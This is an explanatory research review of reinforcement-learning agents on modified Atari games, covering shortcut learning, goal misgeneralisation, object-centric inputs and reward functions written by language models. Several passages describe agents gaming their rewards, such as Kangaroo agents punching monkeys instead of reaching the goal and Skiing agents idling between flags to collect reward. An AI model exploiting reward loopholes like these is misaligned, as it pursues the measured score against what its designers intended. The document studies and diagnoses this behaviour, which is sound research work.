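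The results from 2024 make the Kangaroo score harder still to interpret, because agents trained on the easier version did no better on it:

| Variation | PPO trained on the original, original → variation | PPO trained and tested on the variation | People, original → variation | Random play on the variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 → 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 | 0 |
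| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 → 0 | 0 | 7,320 → 50,000 (the cap) | 0 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks that stay still | 313 → 265 | 991 | 4,916 → 29,360 | 59 |

In the first two rows, an agent trained on the original, an agent trained on the variation and a player pressing buttons at random all score 0, so these results cannot show that training on the original taught the wrong lesson. The 2024 agents had much less training than those of 2025, so an agent trained for longer on the easier Kangaroo might have found the joey, but the 2025 study included no agents trained on the variations.

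In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues tried a third version of Kangaroo, called Safe and Close, which removes the dangers and starts the player on a randomly chosen floor. PPO agents trained on this version learned to reach the joey. The network and algorithm could therefore learn the rescue once the agent started close enough to find the reward.

Blüml and colleagues still have a sound, though narrower, reply. A score of 13,525 in Kangaroo looks like evidence that an agent can rescue the joey, but the result on the easier version shows that it can't do so reliably even with no obstacles. Whether the fault lies with the agent or with how the game awards points, this result supports their conclusion that training and testing in the same environment is not enough to obtain human-like intelligence.

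To decide how much of a loss needs explaining, an experimenter could keep a record of where an agent's points come from in the original game. A rough prediction for the variation is then:

expected score = original score − points from whatever the variation removes

Suppose an agent scores 1,000 in Ms. Pac-Man, 300 of it from eating ghosts. With the ghosts caged, it should still score about 700 from pellets and fruit, or more if it survives longer. If it scored 200, the missing ghost points would explain only 300 of the 800 points lost. In Kangaroo, if nearly all of an agent's points came from monkeys, it should score close to 0 without them.

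Some variations remove a danger but leave the same points available. For example, HackAtari can give the submarine in Seaquest unlimited oxygen while sharks and enemy submarines keep appearing. An agent that shoots until its oxygen runs out should then be able to keep shooting and score more. If its score fell instead, a lack of available points could not explain the drop.

At the other extreme, a modification of the racing game Enduro, listed by Delfosse and colleagues for JAXtari, removes all the other cars. Even a perfect driver would fail this version, because the player progresses by overtaking a set number of cars each day. It looks like a simplification because there is nothing left to crash into.

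### Stopped cars and still ice

Freeway with stopped cars is a much better test, because each crossing still earns one point. In 2025, PPO's average fell from about 31 crossings to 7.56 when all the cars stopped, a loss of roughly three-quarters. IMPALA's rose from 33 to 35, and the human participants averaged 36. (The paper's list of agent scores prints the label for a related variation, "stop all cars edge", on two rows. Its other lists identify the row with these scores as the version in which all cars stop.)

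The project page by Blüml and colleagues uses this failure as one of its main examples, and it is a good one. The chicken in Freeway can move only up and down, and Delfosse and colleagues say the stopped cars in their 2024 version let any agent cross safely. If the same is true of the 2025 version, an agent could get close to the maximum score by holding the joystick up for the whole game. Moving up also earned the reward in training, yet PPO must have spent most of its time standing still or moving back down.

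PPO may have been waiting for gaps in the traffic. In the original game, pausing when a car is close to the chicken's path works because the car soon moves on, but an agent that waits for a stopped car to move would wait for the rest of the game. The stationary cars may also have disrupted the network's policy, so that its choices no longer followed any sensible pattern. In either case, the policy depended on the cars moving, although crossing the road does not require it. The first three steps of the argument hold here.

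Success on this variation is weaker evidence of what an agent learned than failure is. A policy that always moves up would pass as easily as one that responds to traffic. IMPALA's 35 crossings therefore show that stopped cars did not disrupt it, but they are not evidence that it had learned to respond to traffic in the original game.

Frostbite with still ice is a milder case. Jumps earn the same points as before, and people scored six times as much on average, although their scores varied widely. The PPO agents trained on the original game lost little but did not benefit from the still ice. After subtracting the score from random play, they earned only 22% as much as agents trained on still ice.

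Scoring no higher on an easier game is weaker evidence that an agent learned the wrong lesson than scoring lower. A player who has practised jumping between moving pieces of ice may time the jumps in a way that also works when the ice is still, but doesn't take full advantage of it. People seem to have noticed the opportunity and changed their play. An agent with a fixed network can't try a new approach, although its policy may happen to work well in the changed game.

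### Agents that did better on the easier version

The third step, that scores collapse, is true of many results but not all. Blüml and colleagues also found that scores rose on some variations. In Star Gunner, they rose when the enemy flyers stayed still. In Asterix, IMPALA's score rose 68-fold when the player's character became Obelix.

Still flyers did not lower scores in Star Gunner, so the failure in Freeway cannot be because stationary objects disrupt every network trained on moving ones. The results may differ because the objects require different things of the player. Even an agent that hardly aims will find a stationary target easier to hit, but stationary cars are easier to avoid only if the agent does not wait for them to leave.

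Part of the gain in Asterix probably comes from objects being worth more points, since people scored about 15 times as much as before. But even if every object were worth 15 times as many points, IMPALA would still have collected about 4.5 times as many objects as before, while PPO's score fell.

The argument therefore has to be made separately for each agent on each variation. PPO's failure on Freeway with stopped cars supports a conclusion about what PPO learned in Freeway, but not about what IMPALA learned, since IMPALA trained on the same game and passed.

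### A wrong goal or a lost skill

Even where the argument holds, it does not show whether the agent learned a wrong goal or a skill that works only in familiar conditions.

The clearest example of an agent learning the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which Langosco and colleagues moved the coin away from the end of the level. The evidence was that the agent failed to collect the coin, still avoided obstacles skilfully, and ran to the end of the level so consistently that anyone watching could tell what it was trying to reach.

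Delfosse and colleagues point out that CoinRun belongs to a collection of games that generate new levels automatically and vary how the objects look. The agent had therefore trained on many different levels, but it still learned the wrong goal because the coin was always at the end of the level.

The Kangaroo test cannot provide evidence of this kind. If an agent's goal is to punch monkeys, it cannot show that it can still punch them once they are removed. The equivalent experiment in CoinRun would be to remove the end of the level, so that the agent has nothing to run towards. To show that an agent learned the wrong goal, the experimenter has to keep both possible targets in the game and separate them.

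JAXtari has modifications that could do this for Kangaroo. One starts the player on the second floor, nearer to the joey, and leaves the monkeys in the game. An agent that has learned to rescue the joey should climb, and one that has learned to punch monkeys should wait for them or go towards them. Another modification draws the joey as a monkey. If an agent ignored the usual joey but climbed towards the one that looked like a monkey, this would be strong evidence that it had learned to seek out monkeys.

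An experimenter can also test for a suspected wrong goal directly by measuring both the intended reward, R, and the suspected one, R′, on the original game and on the variation. In CoinRun, R counts coins collected and R′ counts levels in which the agent reaches the end. If R falls sharply on the variation while R′ stays high, the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. If both fall sharply, the agent has probably lost the ability to play, or the experimenter has guessed the wrong R′.

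A guess about an agent's goal has to come before the test, because for any behaviour someone can invent a reward that it maximises, even if the reward is just for doing exactly that. If an agent presses itself into a corner in Boxing, someone could say that its goal is to be in the corner. That claim is informative only if it correctly predicts what the agent will do in a situation nobody has tried yet.

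In Freeway, it would be useful to record the chicken's height at each step. If PPO waits for stopped cars to pass, the chicken should spend most of its time just below lanes where a car stands near its path, and it should start moving again when that car is moved further away. PPO would then be competently avoiding a danger that no longer exists. If the chicken stops at places unrelated to the cars, or wanders up and down, the network can probably no longer play the game competently.

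A little further training would add the kind of evidence that the definition by Shah and colleagues calls for. If PPO returned to 30 crossings after a small fraction of the practice a new agent needs, most of its skill must have survived. If it took as long as a new agent, little of what it had learned was useful on the new version.

### The 2026 JAXtari results

In the 2026 JAXtari evaluation, Delfosse and colleagues repeated the test on rebuilt games. They trained PPO agents on 15 of them, including Pong, Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, then ran the agents on modified versions without further training. Performance fell on most combinations of game and modification, including simplifications, and rarely improved. The paper charts the performance change for each combination, with confidence intervals, but does not list the individual scores.

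Agents still failed in JAXtari, which can change the rules themselves. This answers the possible objection that some of the earlier failures came from unnoticed glitches caused by HackAtari's memory writes. The team also reports that agents find the same shortcuts in both systems, for example in Kangaroo and Bank Heist.

The results are less useful for the argument about simplifications because the evaluation had no human participants. The team labels each modification by its expected effect, so the developers judge which versions are easier. That judgement is safe for some versions. In the shooting game Phoenix, one modification makes the player invincible. An agent playing exactly as before should score at least as much, because the game would continue where the agent used to lose a life. The judgement is much less certain for other versions. In Gravitar, where the player flies a spaceship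 past planets, one modification switches off gravity. This makes steering simpler for someone who knows about the change, but a pilot who has learned to correct for gravity would keep doing so.

The overall average also includes many changes that should lower an agent's score. In Beam Rider, one modification doubles the enemies' speed and another gives the player only one life. In Phoenix, one takes away 50 points for each shot. The average over all modifications could therefore be negative even if agents did well on the easier games, so the relevant results are those for individual simplifications.

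Delfosse and colleagues also interpret the absolute size of the changes, which is well above zero, as evidence of consistent collapses. The signed results do show that most changes were losses. But the absolute size would also be well above zero if the typical loss were 30%, which would not be a collapse.

Two details of the setup could have made the agents more fragile than those in the 2025 study. The agents trained for only a fifth as long, at 10 million steps, or 40 million frames. They also trained without sticky actions, so their controls always worked and they had less reason to learn to recover from small surprises. Each game began with up to 30 steps of doing nothing, which added some variety, but an agent can still come to rely on precise timing after that. Repeating the evaluation with sticky actions would show how much of the loss comes from this reliance.

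Some of the 15 games are of little use for testing PPO. The JAXtari team chose Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a maze of rooms for treasure, partly because rewards are so rare, and standard algorithms struggle with it in both systems. An agent that scores no better than random play on the original has no learned performance to lose on an easier version, so its performance change is little evidence of what it learned.

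## Whether other kinds of agent cope better

Most of the agents discussed so far learned from pixels. Such an agent has to recognise the ball in a picture and decide where to move, and a change to the game can disrupt either step. Researchers have therefore tested object-centric agents, which receive the objects directly and so do not have to learn to recognise them. These agents can still learn to follow the wrong object.

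### From pixels to rules

Suppose that in one frame of Pong the ball is at vertical position 120, the opponent's paddle at 118 and the agent's paddle at 60. In their 2025 paper on object-centric attention, Blüml and colleagues compared six ways of presenting such a frame to a PPO agent:

- **Pixels.** The agent receives the usual small grey frames.
- **Object masks.** Software finds a box around each object and blacks out everything else. The objects keep their own appearance.
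- **Binary masks.** Every box is plain white, so the ball and the paddles differ only in size and shape.
- **Class masks.** Each type of object has its own uniform shade.
- **Planes.** Each type of object has its own black-and-white picture, so one shows only the ball and another only the opponent's paddle.
- **Object vector.** There is no picture. The agent receives a list of numbers, including 120, 118 and 60, from the last two frames.

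Masks and planes are images, so they suit the same kind of network as pixels. An object vector usually goes into a simpler network that treats each number as a separate input.

SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents), which Delfosse and colleagues introduced in 2024, turn the list of objects into relations that a person can read, such as the vertical distance between the ball and the agent's paddle. The policy chooses its actions from these relations. The developers can then convert the policy into a decision tree, a series of tests such as "if the ball is more than five pixels below the paddle, move down".

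### The 2025 comparison

In their 2025 study of simplified games, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues tested object-centric agents alongside the six pixel-based algorithms. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in performance, at about 20%. Object-centric agents in general coped with recolouring, which had ruined the performance of most pixel-based agents in Boxing and Breakout, but they mostly failed when the gameplay changed.

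These agents resist recolouring partly because OCAtari can read positions from the console's memory, where colour makes no difference. An agent that relied on a detector trained on ordinary screenshots might do worse.

The agents with masks or planes had only a fifth as much training as the pixel agents, which complicates the comparison. Shorter training might leave an agent less skilled, but could also make it look more robust. In tests by Farebrother and colleagues, longer training eventually lowered DQN's scores on altered versions of Freeway.

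The object-centric attention paper avoids this problem, because all its PPO agents trained for 40 million frames. The general pattern was still that masks and planes helped with visual changes, but the agents remained sensitive to changes in the game's rules.

Leaving out the background can also remove something the agent needs. In River Raid, the masks omit the river, but agents trained with them still scored about as well as pixel agents on the original game, apparently because they had learned the river's course by playing. When Blüml and colleagues straightened the river, the scores of agents with masks or planes fell from about 8,000 to between 2,700 and 2,950, while the pixel agents' score fell only from 7,849 to 6,689.

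One remedy is to keep both kinds of input. In *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026) studied planes, which they call "object channels". Each channel is a map of zeros and ones that lines up with the screen, so an ordinary image network can use it without modification. They tested agents on altered Atari games without retraining. The channels made the agents substantially more robust and kept scores on the original games competitive. Adding the channels to raw pixels also made agents more robust than pixels alone did, and the agents learned from less data. In River Raid, a combined input would keep the banks visible, but it would also bring back the colours that a network can come to depend on.

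### Why IMPALA did better than other pixel agents

In the 2025 study, IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of 15 games but stayed above the human reference on average, because it started far above the reference in many games. An agent with a human-normalised score of 4 that loses 60% still has 1.6.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues offered explanations for IMPALA's relative success but did not test them by ablation (removing one feature at a time and retraining). Possible explanations include its network and its training on many copies of the game at once. A proper test would give PPO and IMPALA the same network, number of frames and number of parallel games, then vary each separately.

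Another study suggests that the algorithm may matter less than the details of training. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained pixel-based PPO agents for 40 million frames and swapped the boxers' positions in Boxing. The agents' average score fell only from 92 to 91. In the 2025 study, the score of PPO agents trained for 200 million frames fell from 99 to 57 after the same swap. The difference between these two sets of PPO agents is about as large as the difference between PPO and IMPALA in the 2025 study.

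### The shortcut in a list of objects

An agent that receives a list of objects instead of an image can still learn to play Pong by following the opponent's paddle rather than the ball, because the list includes the opponent's position. The list may even make this shortcut easier to learn, since the network no longer has to find the paddle in an image.

The results of Blüml and colleagues for Pong fit this explanation. All six kinds of agent had learned to win the original game 21–0.

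| Input | Original | Lazy enemy | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 21 | −4 | not given |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11 | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8 | 21 |
| Planes | 21 | 12 | 21 |
| Object vector | 21 | −21 | −21 |

The object vector gave the worst possible result, although it contained the ball's exact position. The object masks, which are much less precise, gave nearly perfect play.

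The paper's explanation is that image networks analyse small neighbourhoods of the picture. The ball is next to the agent's paddle when the paddle hits it, while the opponent is on the other side of the screen, so the ball may be easier for such a network to use than the opponent. But pixel agents have the same kind of network and still lost to the lazy enemy, so this can only be part of the explanation. The masked agents' results also varied, with a confidence interval of −2 to 20 for binary masks, so they don't establish that masks solve the problem.

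### Positions relative to the player

The object vectors above use absolute positions, measured from a corner of the screen. Derstroff and colleagues measured positions from the player instead. In the Pong example, the ball's vertical position becomes 120 − 60 = 60 and the opponent's becomes 118 − 60 = 58.

This makes the agent immune to a shift of the whole scene. If every object moves by c, the shift cancels out:

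(b + c) − (p + c) = b − p

Here b is the ball's position and p is the player's. The agent receives the same input as before, so it makes the same choice.

Relative positions do not rule out the Pong shortcut, however. Take an agent that aims for w × b + (1 − w) × o, a mixture of the ball's position b and the opponent's position o. The distance it wants to move is:

w × (b − p) + (1 − w) × (o − p)

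Both differences are in the relative list, so the agent can still use any value of w.

The team trained five kinds of PPO agent on 13 games and tested them without retraining on one HackAtari variation for each of ten games. Two kinds received the objects' absolute positions, two received relative positions and one received pixels. One kind in each pair used a simple network and the other used a transformer, which treats the objects as an unordered set. Each loss in the table is an interquartile mean, measured from the lowest possible score rather than from the score of random play. The other rows give the score on the original game, then on the variation.

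| Test | Pixels | Absolute, simple network | Relative, simple network | Absolute, transformer | Relative, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss over the HackAtari variations | 7% | 62% | 7% | 30% | 4% |
| Loss when the whole scene shifts | 88% | 44% | 5% | 50% | 1% |
| Pong, hidden opponent | 17 → 17 | 18 → −19 | 18 → 18 | 18 → −20 | 13 → 14 |
| Freeway, stopped cars | 32 → 32 | 31 → 0 | 32 → 32 | 31 → 8 | 32 → 32 |
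| Frostbite, repositioned ice | 285 → 46 | 516 → 32 | 288 → 168 | 258 → 118 | 261 → 215 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, another maze | 3,907 → 466 | 2,399 → 128 | 3,643 → 241 | 217 → 413 | 2,449 → 214 |

Relative positions clearly helped both networks. They also raised scores on the original games. The transformer's human-normalised score rose from 0.54 to 1.10, compared with 0.69 for pixels. But the agents with relative positions were hardly more robust than pixel agents on the ten HackAtari variations. Those variations therefore seem to have been fairly easy for pixel agents, whereas the shifted scene was much harder for them.

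The Pong result shows that agents given relative positions did not need the opponent's position, even though it was available in training. The experiment does not explain why they learned a better policy. A hidden opponent may be an easier test than a lazy one, whose position is visible but misleading. In the object-centric attention paper, all the masked agents won 21–0 with the opponent hidden but did worse against the lazy opponent.

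Every agent that had learned the original Ms. Pac-Man failed in the new maze. The transformer with relative positions lost 91% of its score there, though its interquartile mean loss of 4% hides this failure. An agent cannot work out where the walls are from the ghosts' positions relative to the player.

Someone also has to choose the reference object. Derstroff and colleagues tested this in Tag, a simple game in which the agent chases a target among moving distractors. The transformer made 22.4 catches per episode when it measured positions from the player, 20.7 from the target and 0.7 from a distractor. Part of the improvement therefore comes from a person's knowledge of what matters in the game.

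### Deleting the shortcut

With SCoBots, a person can remove a shortcut directly. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues inspected the policy and found that it relied on the opponent's position, so they trained the agent without any information about the opponent. This removes the term containing o from the formula above, and the agent has to use the ball. It can therefore play against a lazy or hidden opponent.

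This is a stronger guarantee than a good test score, but the agent cannot watch the opponent to aim away from it, as a skilled player might. The person also has to recognise which features are unnecessary. For example, the SCoBots team argued that an agent needs the skier's orientation to play Skiing, but Blüml and colleagues found that agents without it scored within about 2% of those that had it. They could probably infer the direction from successive frames.

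Another approach is to learn how the game works before choosing how to play. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) introduced COMET, which fits formulas to the movements of objects and uses a language model to label the variables. The developers tested it on Pong and Freeway. In principle, this could avoid the Pong shortcut. Between bounces, the ball's next position is exactly its current position plus its velocity, while the opponent's paddle predicts it only roughly. Choosing the most accurate formula therefore favours leaving the opponent out, which training an agent only on the score does not.

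### Repairing rules automatically

*Kintsugi*, by Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), automates the editing of a readable policy. The policy is a collection of rules, conditions and goals that an ordinary program executes. Between attempts at a task, a language model reads the record of what went wrong and proposes a small edit. If K is the current collection and K′ the edited one, the system normally accepts the edit only when:

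success on the target tasks: K′ > K
success on the protected tasks: K′ ≥ K

It can also accept an edit that leaves success on the target tasks unchanged but improves how the agent completes them, for example with fewer invalid actions. The language model is not used when the policy runs.

In one example, an agent carries an object to a closed cabinet and repeatedly tries to put it inside. The repair adds a rule to open the cabinet first. The system then checks that the agent can still use open cabinets and surfaces that do not open.

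Cao and colleagues started with no task rules on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Three rounds of editing added 13 rules and raised success from 0% to 100% of 134 games. The first round fixed 41 games that involved moving objects, the second fixed 18 that required a light, and the third fixed 75 that involved cleaning, heating or cooling. None of the edits broke a group that already worked. These three groups make up the whole final test, so the result is better evidence that the edits worked than that they would extend to new kinds of task.

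The method did less well where the rules had to control continuous movement. It succeeded in 68 of 75 attempts at simulated robot tasks in RoboSuite, and most of the failures were on the harder tasks. On WebShop, a shopping task, it succeeded 52% of the time, against 51% for the best earlier system in the comparison.

In the JAXtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues name Kintsugi as a way to repair brittle game policies. A Pong agent that follows the opponent wins the original game, so its record there contains no failure to repair. The experimenter would need to make Lazy Enemy the target task and the original game the protected task.

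### Training on randomised variations

Randomised training could remove a shortcut without anyone editing the policy. Suppose a fraction q of the training games use the lazy enemy. In 2025, PPO scored 18 on the original and −15 on this variation, so an agent with the same shortcut would average:

18 × (1 − q) − 15 × q = 18 − 33q

An agent that follows the ball and scores 18 in both versions would average 18. With q = 0.2, an agent that uses the shortcut averages 6.6 points less per game, so the reward now favours following the ball. With q = 0, the two agents earn the same reward.

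As with randomised colours, this works only for cues that the variations disrupt, but the experimenter need not know which of those cues the agent is using. Delfosse and colleagues propose randomising both the behaviour and the appearance of JAXtari games during training, but they have not reported results. A fair test would keep whole kinds of change, such as new mazes, out of training, as well as particular colours or speeds.

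Derstroff and colleagues used a related method to train agents for simulated table football. They randomised which rods each side controlled, so that the agents practised many different situations. A transformer with relative positions conceded only 73 of 50,000 goals against the same network with absolute positions. Both had the randomised training, so the gap reflects the use of relative positions rather than the randomisation. Varied practice alone did not make up for a poor choice of input.

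### Agents that understand instructions

An experimenter can tell a general model trained on text and images what the goal is, an advantage none of these agents have. In Kangaroo, for example, a language model could get the same description of the game as a human player, so it would not have to infer from the score that it should rescue the joey.

Waytowich and colleagues tested multimodal language models as Atari players in *Atari-GPT* (2024), with the models choosing the joystick commands themselves. The models played poorly, but that result is no guide to how well the much stronger models of 2026 would play. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that newer models could either control a JAXtari game directly or write a program that plays it. A program would be easier to inspect for shortcuts and would not need to call the model several times a second.

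A model that has been told the rules in words may still play badly. When Cao and colleagues gave a language model the finished ALFWorld rules in its prompt, its success rate rose only from 39.5% to 50%. When it could look up the rules with software tools, it reached 97.8%. A test on Atari should therefore measure a model's understanding of the goal separately from its ability to act on that goal, for example by asking the model to explain what it should do before it plays.

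The experimenter could run each model on the original and altered games, with and without a description of the goal. The altered games would be especially useful because a general model was probably trained on text about the originals. In Kangaroo without monkeys, advice to punch monkeys for points would be useless, but a model that correctly interpreted the instruction to rescue the joey could still follow it.

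## Changes to what is rewarded

Changing only the reward has no effect on how a trained agent plays, because the reward is not among the inputs to its policy. The probability of a particular game, written out step by step, shows this:

P(game) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | φ(s₀)) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | φ(s₁)) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Here π is the policy, and the reward rule R does not appear, so an experimenter who changes only R could rescore recordings of old games instead of running a new test.

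The performance change can therefore be large even if the agent does nothing new. One JAXtari modification of Pong gives the player 2 points for speeding up the ball. Suppose the game adds these points to the usual score. An agent that scores 18 and speeds up the ball 30 times in a game would then score 78, and random play, which scores −20.6 and speeds up the ball once, would score −18.6. The agent's margin over random play would grow from 38.6 to 96.6, a performance change of +1.5, with the same joystick commands.

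In Seaquest, the player gets an extra submarine for every 10,000 points, so changing the game's own score could also change how many submarines the player gets. HackAtari's reward hook avoids this by replacing only the reward that the agent receives.

Other kinds of agent could respond to a new objective without more training. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | o, g), receives a description g of the goal along with the observation o, so an experimenter can change g and see whether the agent pursues the new goal. The agents in the HackAtari and JAXtari experiments have no goal input.

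Researchers may change a reward to test whether an agent can adapt, which requires further training on the new reward. They may instead change it because they suspect that the original score does not reflect the goal its designers intended. They can check this by comparing how many points the intended behaviour and its alternatives earn. To show that a replacement reward is better, they need a separate measure of the goal, such as how often the player reaches the joey in Kangaroo, because earning more of the new reward shows only that an agent can learn it.

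### Kangaroo

In the HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys in Kangaroo earns 4.5 times as many points as reaching the joey, which is the goal in the game's manual. A better learning algorithm might therefore only make an agent punch more efficiently. This is reward misspecification, in which the reward favours behaviour other than what was intended.

Goal misgeneralisation is a different problem from the one in Kangaroo, where the reward itself favours unintended behaviour. In CoinRun, a player that collects as much reward as possible in the training game collects the coin, as intended, and the agent's wrong goal shows only when the coin moves. In the original Kangaroo, such a player punches monkeys, so anyone who watches an agent play can see the problem without an altered version.

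Reward clipping, the usual practice of rescaling every gain to +1, complicates the comparison of points. But it cannot fully explain the punching. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents without clipping in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the paper that introduced SCoBots, and these agents also failed to reach the joey.

The SCoBots team then added a reward for progress. Agents earn it by moving left on even-numbered floors and right on odd-numbered ones, and earn a fifth as much per pixel for moving up. Moving back subtracts as much as moving forward added, so an agent gains nothing by pacing. Agents with this reward completed the level every time. This is good evidence that the replacement worked, because level completion is measured separately from either reward.

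The guided agents also had a higher game score, 4,050 compared with 2,777 without guidance. The unguided agents had therefore not found the best way to score either, so misspecification was not their only problem. The team had also removed some input features from the guided agents, which may account for part of the gain. Even 4,050 is far from the maximum, since PPO scored 13,297 in an older version of the environment.

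### Skiing

In the original Skiing, according to the SCoBots paper, the agent loses 3 to 7 points at every step for the time that has passed, and the gates count only at the end. The HackAtari paper's description of the reward as a single score at the end of the run is therefore not quite accurate. The SCoBots paper gives the unit as seconds, but hundredths of a second fit better, since an agent makes about 15 decisions per second. The five-second penalty for missing a gate would then be 500 points.

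With a discount factor of 0.99, the end-of-run penalty for missed gates barely affects early decisions. In a 40-second run of about 600 decisions, missing the first gate lowers the discounted return at that point by 500 × 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 1.2 points, which is less than the time penalty for a single step. Clipping makes the problem worse, because the entire penalty at the end then counts as −1, the same as any other step. Even without clipping, the SCoBots team's pixel-based PPO agents averaged about −23,000, below random play at −17,098.

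HackAtari's replacement reward reads memory cell 107, which counts down from 32 as the skier passes gates. In outline, the code is:

```
last = 32

at every step:
    gates = RAM[107]
    reward = 100 if gates != last else 0
    last = gates
```

The agent now receives a reward as soon as it passes a gate. But the new reward doesn't account for speed, so a slow run through all the gates receives the same total reward as a fast one. Discounting gives the agent some reason to hurry during training, because each step of delay reduces a gate's value by 1%. After the last gate, the agent has no reason to finish the run.

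The code also rewards the agent for any change in the counter, including a reset. The printed code never resets its stored value between runs, so if one run ends with the counter at 5 and the next starts with it back at 32, the agent receives 100 points without passing a gate.

One false reward per run is a small error, but training often uses several copies of the game at once. If two copies shared the stored value, with one counter at 30 and the other at 25, they could trigger a reward at every step. A safer version would keep a separate value for each copy and give a reward only when the counter falls.

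The first replacement reward in SCoBots caused a different problem in Skiing. It depended on agents' horizontal distance from the next two flags, and an agent learned to stop between them. With an added reward for downhill speed, agents averaged −6,530, compared with −4,336 for a human player. This closed 83% of the gap between random play and the human score.

### A language model's reward for Seaquest

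HackAtari also tests a reward written by a language model, which is meant to encourage more pacifist play in Seaquest by giving agents points for rescuing divers.

The team gave ChatGPT 3.5 a short description of the game and the definitions of its objects, leaving out those related to the score. The resulting code gives these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The submarine touches a diver | +0.1 |
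| A torpedo hits an enemy | +0.05 |
| The submarine touches an enemy | −0.1 |
| An enemy missile hits the submarine | −0.05 |
| Oxygen is at 20 or below | −0.05 per step |
| Oxygen is at 10 or below | a further −0.1 per step |

Shooting two enemies earns as much as touching one diver, so this is not a pacifist reward. An agent that shoots 20 enemies and collects five divers earns 1.0 from shooting and 0.5 from the divers. Shooting is probably rewarded because the description includes "blasting enemy subs and killer sharks" in the goal.

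The code gives a reward when the submarine touches a diver, but none for rescuing six divers by bringing them to the surface.

The oxygen penalties can outweigh everything else. Ten steps at the lowest oxygen level take less than a second of play and reduce the reward by 1.5, as much as 15 divers add. Touching an enemy reduces it by only 0.1, less than a single step at that oxygen level. If a new submarine starts with a full tank, an agent that is short of oxygen has a short-term incentive to crash.

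PPO agents trained on this reward learned to earn more of it, and Delfosse and colleagues concluded that the model had produced a useful reward function. But they did not report how many divers the agents rescued or how many enemies they shot, so the experiment does not show that the agents became more peaceful. They also did not say whether they clipped the reward during training. With the usual clipping, touching a diver and shooting an enemy would both have counted as +1.

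### Learning from a description of the game

Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *OCALM*, tested whether agents could learn Atari games from rewards written by a language model, without access to the score. Their method has four steps:

1. The language model receives a description of the game and the definitions of its objects.
2. It writes functions for useful relations between objects, such as whether two of them collide.
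3. It uses these functions to write a reward, then rescales the reward to between −1 and 1.
4. A PPO agent trains on the result for 10 million frames.

For comparison, a shorter version asked for a reward directly, without the relations or the separate rescaling step. The table gives the agents' scores in the actual games, averaged over three seeds.

| Game | Trained on the original reward | Trained on the full method's reward | Trained on the shorter version's reward | Random play |
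|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.8 | 32.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 16.4 | −15.8 | −20.7 |
| Seaquest | 1,132 | 672 | 243 | 68 |
| Skiing | −23,921 | −28,578 | −30,000 | −17,098 |

In Freeway and Pong, agents trained with the full method scored almost as well as agents trained with the original reward. Kaufmann and colleagues also call the Seaquest result competitive, but there the agents' margin over random play was only 57% of the margin achieved with the original reward. The Seaquest code has the same logic as the code in the HackAtari paper, but Kaufmann and colleagues credit it to gpt-4-turbo, so it is unclear which model wrote it.

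The game score is a suitable measure here because the aim was to recover the game's own objective from a description. It would be a poor measure of performance under a pacifist reward, since an agent that correctly stopped shooting would score lower.

In Skiing, the full method's reward has much the same flaw as the SCoBots team's first attempt. It gives 0.5 whenever the skier is horizontally between two flags, without checking whether the skier has reached them. A skier who stops in line with a gate can therefore collect the reward at every step. The score of −28,578 fits this explanation. Scores are in hundredths of a second, so this is nearly five minutes, including penalties, compared with 43 seconds for the human score. But agents trained on the original reward also did worse than random play, so the original reward didn't work either.

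Kaufmann and colleagues attribute the shorter version's failure in Freeway to code that could not identify the player's chicken. The printed code also seems to reverse the direction of travel. Vertical positions decrease towards the top of the screen, so moving up is a negative change, which the code penalises. Even if the code had identified the chicken, it would have penalised crossing. People can find such errors by reading the code, which they could not do if the reward came from a neural network.

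However, a loophole found by reading the code does not always lead to bad behaviour, and only watching the trained agent shows whether it uses the loophole. The full method's Freeway reward gives 1 for reaching the top and up to 0.1 per step for being high on the screen. An agent would get more reward by waiting near the top for a dozen steps than by completing the crossing, but the trained agents still averaged 32 crossings.

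### Later methods for writing rewards

OCALM writes the reward once and does not revise it after training. Kaufmann and colleagues contrast this with the earlier methods Eureka and Text2Reward, which use feedback to improve the code over several rounds. Those methods were for robot movement and manipulation, where a program can often measure success directly. In Skiing, revising the reward based on the number of gates passed and the finishing time might have corrected the error.

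More recent methods also give the language model more structure to work with:

- *ARM-FM* (2025) uses foundation models to build reward machines, which track an agent's progress through the stages of a task and can pay differently at each stage. For Seaquest, such a machine could count the divers on board and pay only when the submarine surfaces with six.
- *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (2025) uses language models to evolve reward functions.
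- *MLREF* (2026) reuses modules when designing rewards. A tested module for detecting when a skier passes a gate, for example, could save a model from writing the check again.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) also uses language models to design rewards, but for control tasks. Success on those tasks would not show that a method can handle the delayed rewards and changing objectives of Atari games.

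The language models of late 2026 are much stronger than gpt-4-turbo and would probably make fewer coding errors. They could still write the wrong reward if the experimenter described the wrong goal. For a pacifist version of Seaquest, the experimenter would have to specify that the agent should avoid shooting, and count shots and rescues separately.

### JAXtari's reward modifications

JAXtari includes ready-made reward changes for 17 games. The table lists some of them, each with a measurement that would help show whether the agent still plays the game as intended.

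| Game | Change to the reward | Also measure |
|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | Penalty for punching monkeys | Levels completed |
| Seaquest | Penalty for shooting and killing | Divers brought to the surface |
| Skiing | +1 for passing a gate | Time to finish |
| Freeway | −1 for getting too close to a car | Crossings completed |
| Enduro | +2 on every 20th frame at top speed | Cars overtaken |
| Frostbite | Penalty for collecting fish | Igloos completed |

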